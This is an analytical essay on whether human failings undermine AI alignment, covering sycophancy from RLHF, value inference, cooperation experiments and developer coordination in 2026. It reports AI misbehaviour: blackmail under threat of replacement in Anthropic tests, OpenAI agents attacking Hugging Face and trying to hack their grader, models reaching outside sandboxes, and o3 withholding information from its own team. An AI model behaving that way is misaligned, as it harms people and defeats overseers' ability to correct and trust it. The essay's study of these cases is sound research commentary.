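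Developers then usually ask people to compare two answers to the same request. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and further training pushes the main model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), teaches the model what people approve of in the moment. For example, a rater who likes a reassuring answer about a mole never finds out whether the mole was cancerous.

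Developers also write down principles, and may have a model grade answers against them in place of human raters. These principles are stated values, like the text of a treaty. Their writers have time to think, so the principles may be closer to reflective values than a hurried rater's judgments are. But a principle such as "be honest" doesn't settle how much to tell a frightened patient, so the grading model has to fill the gap with what it learned earlier. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) treats reward models, preference data and written principles as proxies that may miss what people intended.

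Once a model is in use, people supervise it by approving or blocking its actions, and developers train away faults that somebody reports. This teaches the model what supervisors notice and object to. If a programmer clicks "approve" on everything a coding agent proposes, the record doesn't show which proposals he would have rejected had he read them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that developers should check approval against independent measures of oversight quality. It adds that the growing use of feedback from other AI systems makes human correction even less dependable.

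The collective failures that pessimists usually cite, such as wars and broken climate pledges, reach a model mainly through text. Ratings and supervision are more likely to pass on the failings of individuals, who may be in a hurry or enjoy hearing that they are right.

### Why choices alone don't reveal values

An AI could also try to infer what people value from their choices, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. But people make mistakes, so the AI has to work out both their goals and how well they pursue them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone is not enough to tell the two apart.

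Suppose Omar eats in the office canteen every day and always takes chips instead of salad. At least four accounts of him fit.

| Account of Omar | Value of chips | Value of salad | How he chooses | What a helpful AI would bring him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 1 | 0 | Takes what he values most | Chips |
| Perverse | 0 | 1 | Takes what he values least | Salad |
| Without values | 0 | 0 | Takes chips out of habit | Either |
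| Weak-willed | 0 | 1 | Takes what smells best | Salad |

Watching Omar for longer doesn't show which account is right. If he also takes the lift instead of the stairs, that fits both a competent Omar who likes lifts and a perverse Omar who likes stairs. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an AI that can already predict what a person would do in every situation, and it still can't tell the two accounts apart. Whatever the AI does, some set of goals that fits all the evidence would make its behaviour at least half as bad as the worst possible.

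Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. But turning the competent Omar into the perverse one only requires reversing his values and his way of choosing, which adds almost nothing to the length of a computer program that describes him. Some useless accounts are among the simplest of all, such as that Omar wants, at each moment, exactly what he then does. The account his friends would give, that he wants to be healthy and gives in to temptation, is more complicated because it has to say how strong the temptation is and when it wins. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and it did so more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human error would need thousands of details like this. (They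 argue for this last point and don't prove it, and their results on simplicity assume a reasonable programming language.)

People make such judgements about each other all the time, and often agree. They must therefore share assumptions that they didn't get from watching behaviour, such as that hardly anybody wants to be ill. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. An AI that asks Omar what he wants needs them too, since it has to assume that he is sincere and knows what he wants. But people's reports of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

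The same ambiguity affects the premise that humanity fails to act on its values. Emissions may be rising because people want a stable climate but are badly organised, or because they want cheap energy and are good at getting it. Calling the record a failure assumes that people mean roughly what they tell pollsters. Jessica Taylor made a different assumption when she replied to mc1soft that values are what people pursue.

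Language models can infer what people want more easily than an AI that only watches them. Their training text is full of people explaining and excusing one another, so they learn the assumptions people usually make about behaviour along with the behaviour itself. Most chatbots would predict that Omar wishes he ate more salad. The proof is therefore less of an obstacle in practice than it first appears. But even if a model can predict what people would prefer on reflection, its training may not have made it act accordingly.

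### Flattery from human ratings

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain how ratings can produce it. They added a mistaken belief to factual questions, as when a user says "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts.

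The effect on the main model depends on how it behaved before. Suppose it agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time, and that training gives an agreeing answer twice the weight of a correcting one. It will then agree

0.3 × 2 ÷ (0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1) = 46%

of the time. If it knew the subject well and agreed only 1% of the time, the same training would bring it to about 2%. So ratings of this kind do the most damage where the model is unsure, which is also where users most need it to be frank.

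Shapira and colleagues tested the mechanism by having a model write several answers and keeping the one a reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward models had favoured agreement, but more truthful on the other prompts. The effect of this selection therefore depends on which answers the ratings favour.

A reward model can learn to favour correction even when most raters like flattery, because a few strong objections to being misled can outweigh many mild preferences for flattery. Suppose that in nine out of ten comparisons raters prefer the flattering answer by 55 to 45, and in the tenth they reject it by 99 to 1. The usual type of reward model works with the logarithm of the odds, which is about 0.2 in each of the nine and −4.6 in the tenth. The average is about −0.3, so the model learns to favour correction.

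Shapira and colleagues tested reward models, not the raters themselves, and companies' private reward models may be better. But they cite earlier research by Mrinank Sharma and others, who found that raters favour answers that match the user's beliefs, even after allowing for how truthful the answers are. Raters may find agreement kinder, or they may share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are an important cause, the bias should be worst when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, though Shapira and colleagues only conjecture this.

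They also work out the smallest correction to the reward that would stop this training from increasing sycophancy. The correction requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when an answer endorses a mistake only by leaving something out. Kazeev and Phan's minimum standard of accuracy and honesty would forbid such answers, but someone would still have to recognise them. Flattery is nevertheless the best-documented human failing that training passes on to an AI.

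### Whether models act on the values they state

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, looked for a gap between the values models report and the actions they choose. They collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit, on subjects such as careers, money and marriage, and had two models write possible actions, each expressing one of the ten values that Schwartz and Bardi compared across nations. For example, a person with a job offer abroad and a sick mother might take the job (achievement) or stay (benevolence). Ten models chose among these actions and also filled in a standard questionnaire about their values.

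The values in the models' questionnaire answers correlated with their choices at only 0.32, where 1 would be a perfect match. For the 47 people who took both tests properly, the figure was 0.41. On this measure, the models were slightly less consistent than people.

The models also made almost identical choices, although five came from American companies and five from Chinese ones. The choices of every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or above, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The models' average choices correlated with the average person's at 0.99. Training seems to have given all ten models the priorities of a typical participant and little of the disagreement between participants. All the participants were born in the United States, so these results don't show how well the models would match people from other countries.

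The correlation of 0.32 is weaker evidence of hypocrisy than it looks. When Huang and colleagues repeated some scenarios, people gave the same answer only 69% of the time, and such inconsistency lowers any correlation. Someone can also value achievement in general and still think a particular stranger should stay with his mother. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that the result depends heavily on how researchers ask the questions. Letting models express no preference when stating their values made those values match their later choices much better. Letting them answer "depends" in the scenarios reduced the correlation to around zero or below, because many models gave that answer nearly every time.

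### Models in cooperation games

Choosing what somebody else should do is still a kind of talk, but in cooperation games, each agent's choices affect what it and the others receive.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran an early experiment with the public goods game in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. Groups of seven agents played 15 rounds with 20 tokens each, and each agent chose whether to join a group whose members could reward and punish one another. The researchers gave the agents the rules but no goal. Agents running on Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about the same as the 18.3 that people gave in an earlier version. GPT-4o contributed 13.7. Two of OpenAI's first models trained to reason at length before answering, o1-preview and o1-mini, contributed 9.2 and 5.4.

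Even the cooperative models didn't behave much like people. Human players punished more than they rewarded, while Llama gave about 17 rewards for every punishment. All of these models are now obsolete. The gap in cooperation between reasoning models and others has since narrowed, mostly because the others stopped cooperating too.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four social dilemmas. They told each model to maximise its own points. With no further rules, the models obtained 7% of what they could have gained by all cooperating. They did much better under other rules:

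| Rule added to the games | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Players see their partners' past behaviour, and those partners' past partners' | 23% |
| Players see only their partners' past behaviour | 32% |
| The same players meet repeatedly | 59% |
| A mediator acts for players who hand over their decision | 70% |
| Players sign contracts that attach payments to actions | 80% |

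The models designed the contracts and mediators themselves, then voted on which to use. As with Fehr and Gächter's students, changing the rules changed how the same players behaved. The weak effect of reputation is odd, because people tend to treat strangers with a good record well. In the games with reputation, the models cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record.

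We might expect even a selfish model to look after its own future. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of a model a shared energy reserve for 24 rounds. They told each copy to keep its own electricity supply going and warned that heavy use could leave less in the reserve later. The copies couldn't communicate. The reserve refilled fastest when it was half full, and the researchers varied this maximum rate.

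All three models tested kept the reserve healthy when it could refill by 13.75 kilowatt-hours a round and the agents needed 11. When it could refill by only 9.2, the agents ran it down and then faced the shortages themselves, although they could have saved it by switching off some appliances or sharing more of their daytime surplus. Over the whole run, the reserve averaged 39% below the half-full level with GPT-5.4-mini, 46% with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and 58% with Grok-4.3.

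Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that selfish players who valued each round 95% as much as the one before would have preserved the reserve, while players who valued it 90% as much would have drained it about as badly as Grok-4.3 did. They conclude that the models behaved as if they were impatient. But the models didn't know when the game would end, so they may instead have acted as though it would be short. Valuing each round at 90% of the last is like expecting a one-in-ten chance that the game will stop after each round, or about ten rounds in all, and 95% corresponds to about twenty.

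The most surprising failures occurred where models had nothing to lose by cooperating. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, put ten copies of a model in a team and told all of them to maximise the team's total revenue. Each copy had some information that others needed for their tasks and could send it without penalty. To find out why teams fell short, they also ran versions in which software made every request for information and the models answered, and versions in which software answered every request. The table shows each team's output as a share of what perfect players achieved.

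| Model | Ordinary game | Software makes the requests | Software answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

When software answered the requests for information, o3 did almost perfectly, so it understood the task. When software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it mostly didn't. Yadav and colleagues found explicit decisions to withhold information in the reasoning of the weaker teams. A small bonus for sharing improved the results of the models that withheld, even though they had gained nothing by withholding. The evidence on o3-mini is less clear. It answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game but did worse when software made the requests, so the large number of automatic requests may itself have caused the drop.

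These games are relevant to the gap in mc1soft's argument, which works only if an aligned AI takes on people's narrow scope of concern along with their values. Most of the models in *CoopEval* were selfish when Tewolde and colleagues told them to be. This suggests that instructions can set an AI's scope of concern, and developers could choose a wider one. But o3 didn't serve its team even though it was instructed to, so instructions are not always enough. It also isn't obvious that o3 learned this from people, who usually tell a colleague where a file is when they lose nothing by doing so.

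### Coercion and the bad parent

Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that models reproduce the whole range of ways people deal with each other, including the ugly ones. They start from experiments in which Anthropic's researchers put models in invented situations with conflicting goals or a threat of replacement, and many leading models resorted to blackmail. Sornette, Lera and Wu think the models had learned blackmail from people, while commentators tended to see a malfunction.

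The anthropologist Alan Fiske holds that people everywhere deal with one another in four basic ways, by sharing as members of one group, by rank, by taking equal turns, and by price. Blackmail combines rank and price. The blackmailer dictates terms, as a superior would, and names a price for silence, as a trader would. On this view, blackmail differs in degree from debt traps, unequal treaties and take-it-or-leave-it contracts, which are common in the historical record. A model trained on this record has learned that people often turn to coercion when one side holds all the power.

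Most human text is friendly, so models are friendly by default, and training on ratings makes them friendlier. But Sornette and colleagues maintain that this training only changes how readily a model produces each pattern of behavior, without removing any of the patterns. They expect coercive behavior to return under pressure, particularly when the stakes are high and the model has few other options. They compare this to human self-control, which fails when someone is frightened or tempted enough.

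This is a convincing explanation of where a model could have learned blackmail, but it is less useful as a forecast, because almost any behaviour, good or bad, has some human precedent. The claim that training only reweights old patterns may also be less alarming than it sounds. In the sandbox tests described earlier, the rate at which Anthropic's models reached for things outside the sandbox fell from 39% to 3.1% between two versions. If reweighting can do that, it is useful, though a pattern that survives at a low rate still matters in a system that handles a billion tasks a day.

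The 2025 essay that calls humanity a "bad parent" also argues that parents who say "do as I say" teach less than they think if their children see them act differently. Likewise, a list of good principles may not persuade an AI that has seen deceit lead to wealth and status. The essay concludes that reliable alignment may be impossible until society rewards ethical conduct.

If that conclusion were right, alignment would have to wait for a moral reform that nobody knows how to bring about. But it holds only if a model can't learn about deceit without becoming deceitful. Detectives, historians and most readers of crime novels learn about deceit and stay honest. Some children of dishonest parents grow up scrupulous, partly because they have seen the harm dishonesty does.

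### Ideals in the training text

The strongest reason to think a model need not be as bad as its sources is that those sources also contain arguments against human cruelty. A model trained on both slave traders' price lists and the arguments for abolition can explain why the abolitionists were right. Developers can therefore train the model towards an ideal of kindness that it already represents, rather than specify one from scratch.

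Even when the ideals are present, training on a narrow set of examples can bring out something else. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, mentions a striking demonstration in which Jan Betley and others trained a model to write insecure computer code and it began to behave badly on subjects unrelated to code. This result strongly supports the bad parent essay. But the researchers also ran a version in which users asked for the insecure code in order to teach a class on security. The code was just as insecure, but the wider misbehaviour didn't appear, so what the model learned depended on the purpose given for the code.

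That gives some reason to think that explaining principles, in addition to listing them, could help. In October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI reorganised its public description of how its models should behave around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It dropped much of its detailed guidance on style, arguing that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. It is also exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter.

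A model that understands why honesty matters might be honest in situations that no rule covers. But a model taught the reasons might learn to recite them and act on something else, as the models in the questionnaire studies may have done. Reasons are also harder to agree on than rules. Maritain's colleagues could agree on a list of human rights but not on the reasons for them. A developer who teaches reasons has to choose some, and they will come from one tradition more than another.

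### Five bottlenecks in human supervision

When an AI is taught reasons, people still have to judge whether the teaching has worked. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris and colleagues point out that people make judgements at every stage of alignment training, from choosing the data to monitoring the finished system, and that researchers have hardly studied how good those judgements are. They identify five bottlenecks.

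One such failure is that human judgement is biased and depends on context. Psychologists have known for decades that adding a third, irrelevant option can change people's preference between the other two, and that people often stop looking once they find something good enough. A rater comparing two long answers is likely to show both tendencies. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a page of the institute's research agenda, adds moral blind spots to the errors that can enter the training signal. These errors are systematic, so hiring more raters with the same habits would only make the model more confident in them.

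Another difficulty is that people hold different values and disagree about them. Two careful raters can disagree about whether a son should care for his father at home, and averaging their scores hides the disagreement without settling it.

People also have limited attention. Anthropic had to review 9.2 million transcripts in its search for break-ins. At one minute each, this would have taken one person about 85 working years, so Claude reviewed them. This made Claude the supervisor, but Claude had itself been trained using human ratings and carried any faults they had given it.

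Limited counterfactual reasoning is a less familiar problem. To judge whether a chatbot was right to tell a woman to confront her manager, a rater has to imagine what would have happened if she had kept quiet, usually without learning what happened when she spoke up.

The last bottleneck is expertise, because people can't reliably check work they don't understand, and models now do a good deal of such work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers the case in which AI agents do the alignment research themselves. Much of that research involves judgement calls with no clear test of success, and on these tasks human approval is no sign that an answer is correct. Developers also can't count on learning from their mistakes, because a mistaken safety report may lead a company to release an unsafe system before anybody finds the error.

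Voudouris and colleagues think the main task is to amplify human judgement so that it stays reliable on work too difficult for people to judge unaided. Researchers have proposed having two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, or using AI assistants to help people evaluate other AIs. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that these methods have no good way to combine evidence that isn't independent. For example, ten favourable reports from copies of one model may all contain the same mistake.

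Apart from contested values, these are limits of individual people, and they would remain even if every country kept its climate pledges. More money and time would overcome some of them. A company could pay doctors to rate medical answers and give them an hour for each instead of a minute, but it might then release its model months after a competitor that didn't.

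## Whether developers, and the AIs they build, can coordinate

Human coordination failure could affect alignment directly. Each developer might cut its safety work short because it fears that competitors may do the same and gain months on it, and together they might build a badly aligned AI that none of them wanted. This could happen even if humanity is a useless precedent for a machine. Whether it does depends on how a handful of companies and governments behave, and 2026 produced a lot of evidence about that.

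### Harari's paradox of trust

At a conference in Beijing in March 2025, Yuval Noah Harari said that most of the people racing to build AI agree that they should be more cautious (*AI and the Paradox of Trust*). They also argue, he said, that if they don't build it first, a competitor will, and the most ruthless will win. In a WIRED interview excerpted in *Yuval Noah Harari on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he describes them as saying that "we cannot trust our human competitors". But when he asks them whether they will be able to trust the superintelligence they are building, they say yes.

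Harari thinks they have this backwards, because people have thousands of years' experience of one another and none of living with a superintelligence. People know how rivals lie and grab power, and they have also learned to cooperate in ever larger groups, so that strangers now trade across the world.

The two attitudes don't strictly contradict each other. A developer can distrust a rival because their interests conflict, yet trust a machine because it trained the machine itself. But that trust needs evidence that the training works, and there is little. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems.

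A developer that doesn't much trust its own AI may still race to build it, though, if it thinks a rival's would be worse. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is unusually open about this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that building it safely is possible, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Someone in Beijing, or at another American company, can reason the same way about Anthropic. If five developers each believe they are the safest one to build AI, at least four of them are wrong, and all five have a reason to hurry.

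### Whether trust would be enough

The race between AI developers could be an assurance problem, in which each developer would slow down if it were sure the others would, or a social dilemma, in which each would rather keep going even if the others slowed down. Which it is may depend on how dangerous the developers think racing is.

Suppose two companies are competing for profits of 100, and a catastrophe would leave both with nothing. If they go at the same speed, they get 50 each. If one races while the other paces itself, the racer gets 80 and the other 20. If both pace themselves, there is no catastrophe. A confident company thinks the risk of catastrophe is 10% if one company races and 20% if both do. A worried company thinks the risks are 40% and 60%. The table shows the profit each type of company would expect.

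| | Confident company, rival paces | Confident company, rival races | Worried company, rival paces | Worried company, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paces itself | 50 | 18 | 50 | 12 |
| Races | 72 | 40 | 48 | 20 |

Two confident companies face a social dilemma. Each expects a higher payoff from racing whatever the other does, so both race and expect 40 each, although they would expect 50 each if both paced themselves. Two worried companies face an assurance problem. Each prefers to pace itself if the other does, but has to be more than 80% sure that the other will before taking that risk.

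If one company is confident and the other is worried, the confident one races whatever the other does, and the worried one then races too, because a payoff of 20 is better than 12. More trust would not help, because the worried company already predicts correctly what its rival will do. To prevent the race, it would have to change the rival's mind about the danger or get somebody to change the payoffs.

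With these numbers, the game changes from one kind to the other when a company thinks that racing alone carries a 37.5% risk of catastrophe. This assumes that the company would lose only its profits in a catastrophe. If it counts the catastrophe as a loss of 100, perhaps because its staff would be among the dead, the threshold falls to about 17%. People outside the companies would suffer the catastrophe but get little of the profit, so they should want caution at much lower risks than that. An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast, but hardly any of them have a say in when training runs start.

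It is hard to tell which game companies are in from what they say. In both games, a company that holds back alone loses ground, and it would rather have a rule that binds everyone than a race. So a company that calls for common rules, as several have, could be in either game. The informative test is how a company behaves once it believes its rivals are already holding back.

### What developers did in 2026

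In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei (2026) calls them a "fanatically devoted collective" in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. They attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack into the system grading them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group, no better aligned than this one, could take over much of the internet.

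By September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for a slowdown. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, though a consensus might be hard to reach. Anthropic's Dario Amodei published a three-step plan. Each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably.

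In late September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models without waiting for an agreement, and said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, adds that evaluation of these models stopped too. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) counts this as the company's second halt in three months. During the pause, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

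A company acts unilaterally when it acts regardless of what its rivals do, and companies coordinate when each acts because the others do. The pause was unilateral, as were most of the other steps companies took that autumn.

| Step | Who has taken it | Whether it depends on others |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in training, September | OpenAI | No |
| Evaluators inside the company | Anthropic committed in September, OpenAI began in November | No, but the second may have followed the first |
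| Publishing data on training progress | OpenAI in November, Anthropic in December | The second answered the first |
| Waiting 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones | Anthropic | No |
| Common limits on capability | Nobody yet | Yes |
| Federal law on frontier AI | Nobody yet | It would bind every developer it covers |
| International agreement on human control | Nobody yet | Yes |

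Companies have acted alone, and the coordinated steps that would slow everyone are still proposals. The United States and China have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes, but it doesn't slow anyone down.

Two of the unilateral steps seem to have prompted others. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, and two months later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI then published figures on its training progress, and Anthropic replied with its own. This resembles the behaviour of players in a public goods game who give if others give.

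Amodei calls such imitation the "race to the top" and describes one way it works. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them. After a few recruits do this, other companies take more interest in the practice. Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is running two races at once and pulling its rivals along in both. This is a bad tradeoff if the "top" is still not safe enough, as Mowshowitz believes.

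OpenAI may also have been responding to the White House, which had meanwhile published an accord in favor of similar steps across the industry. The steps that companies copied also required fairly little sacrifice. Letting evaluators in is much easier than giving up a lead, and nobody has yet shown that a company would give up a lead because a rival had.

Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own, and it is also delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter article on Amodei's second essay, compares the 14-day wait with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. The difference is roughly that between what the company will do by itself and what it would accept if its rivals had to do the same. Players in both games would behave like this, so the difference doesn't show which game Anthropic is in. Anthropic's share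 price rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors didn't expect the wait to cost much, although one morning's trading is weak evidence.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks a 14-day wait per generation of Claude is hopelessly little. He compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who needs to stop but offers to slow from 90 km/h to 85. He supposes, optimistically, that it would take six more generations of Claude to get from the point where AI starts improving itself to a dangerous level of capability. The waits would then add 12 weeks in total. Their value depends on how much alignment researchers can do in that time, and Amodei himself estimates that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

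Pausing alone probably also sets a company back further than it used to. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that since early 2026, OpenAI's models have improved about seven times faster at predicting text than they did from 2022 to 2025. At that rate, a company that pauses for a week gives up about as much progress as it would have in seven weeks in those earlier years, though the faster pace is also the main reason to want a pause.

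### What a common limit would need

The most specific proposal for a coordinated slowdown came in November from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. He wants companies to adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts text in the first stage of its training. No company would go past a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki admitting that publishing OpenAI's own figures gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

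Anthropic's chief science officer replied within weeks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He offers Anthropic's loss curve in return and says he is eager to work on shared measures, but he sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. For example, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on an index of capabilities and GPT-4o scored 127. If companies limited only the first stage of training, they would have a reason to put more effort into the second, which has its own alignment problems.

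A company could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its loss would be infinite and it would pass under any limit. Auditors would catch that trick, but they would have to read the training code and data to catch subtler ones, and it might be unclear what counts as cheating.

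Larsen and colleagues also worry about progress that companies make but don't use. If companies stop training larger models but keep discovering better methods, one that later breaks the agreement could catch up with the old trend very quickly. The agreement is fragile because the reward for leaving it grows every month. Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would be better than nothing, particularly if a third party judged whether companies were keeping to it. Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify who that would be. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that a later OpenAI proposal, from November 30, leaves open both the first threshold and the evidence needed to pass it.

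That omission looks important because groups in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments failed when they were unsure of the threshold. Nobody knows at what level of capability AI becomes uncontrollable. An agreed limit on loss would give companies an exact figure to coordinate on, but the danger would remain as uncertain as before, so each might think that going slightly past the figure was safe.

Checking compliance conflicts with competition too. Anthropic gave METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, unusual access to judge how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster.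 That is a reasonable aim for a company worried about a race, but a company protecting its lead would also withhold the evidence. Either way, rivals who want to know whether Anthropic is keeping its promises have to rely on METR's word.

Competitors who agree to produce less may also be breaking competition law. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Karpf wants governments involved for a different reason, which is doubt that Anthropic should help decide how fast each developer may go. Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it down, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

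### What governments have offered

A government can help developers coordinate by introducing penalties, as Fehr and Gächter did for their students when they added a punishment stage. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, from December 2026, describes three proposals in the US Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. But a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one, which is the part of the race that worries Amodei most. A draft called the SAFE AI Act would address this more directly by letting the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

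A national law covers only the developers within its reach. On November 30, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, which Britain will lead in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's four aims. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. The public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good.

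None of these aims sets a speed or a penalty, so almost any government could sign them. That makes agreement more likely but less valuable. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Britain intends to seek this agreement before introducing its own AI law. Britain has few of the leading developers, so a British law might achieve little unless other countries act too, but every country that waits for the others makes the same calculation.

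President Trump has been much less keen. Condon reports that in September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information on AI's dangers, and that Trump then told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and would stay ahead. If each government wants the lead, they have a value conflict, since only one can have it. They also share an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, and the Cold War suggests that rivals who want incompatible things can still agree on rules against the worst outcomes. How much they would give up for such rules probably depends on how likely they think a catastrophe is, as it does for the companies.

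The record fits an assurance problem somewhat better for the leading American companies than for the two governments. The companies' leaders describe the risk as large, have responded to some of each other's steps, and are asking for rules that would bind them. But they may expect that those rules will never be adopted.

### Faithful agents with different principals

Suppose developers solve the technical problem, and everyone can buy an AI that tries to do what its principal wants. Two companies fish for cod in the same waters. If both hold back, the stock stays healthy and each earns £6 million a year. If both fish hard, each earns £3 million. If only one fishes hard, it earns £8 million and its rival earns £1 million.

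Each company asks its AI to plan a season that earns as much as possible. Each AI works out that fishing hard earns more, whether the other company holds back (£8 million against £6 million) or also fishes hard (£3 million against £1 million). Both recommend it, and each company earns £3 million, when each would have earned £6 million if both had held back. Neither AI has made a mistake or learned flattery or tribal loyalty from its training data. If one had quietly held back for the sake of the fish, its owner would have lost money and could fairly have complained that it wasn't aligned. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, both AIs are directly aligned, but social alignment has failed.

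Here the argument from human failure does not depend on mc1soft's doubtful premise that an aligned AI will take on human narrowness. The AIs are narrow because their owners asked them to be, so making each one more faithful to its owner would not help.

However, an AI that serves its owner faithfully can also look for better rules. Both owners would gain £3 million a year from a binding agreement to hold back, so such an AI should propose one. The models in Tewolde and colleagues' games did far better once they could sign contracts.

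With software, people can make agreements that they couldn't make otherwise. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. Suppose two fishing companies each submit a program that holds back if the other program is an exact copy of itself and fishes hard otherwise. Both will then hold back. A company that switched to any other program would face a rival that fishes hard, and would earn £3 million at most. So neither has a reason to switch, even if they meet only once and no court enforces the agreement.

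A modern language model is far too large and opaque to read in this way, and a company could show its rival one model and then run another. The companies would need inspectors, as AI developers do.

An agreement can also harm people left out of it. If the two companies cut their catch further than the stock requires, cod becomes more expensive for their customers. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues published an experiment in which simple pricing programs competed in a simulated market. Without communicating, the programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level by punishing any price cut and then gradually returning to the higher price. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also cooperated with one another, but against the wishes of the company that ran them. AIs that coordinate well could therefore solve their principals' dilemmas, exploit everybody else or act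 against the principals themselves.

### When institutions no longer need people

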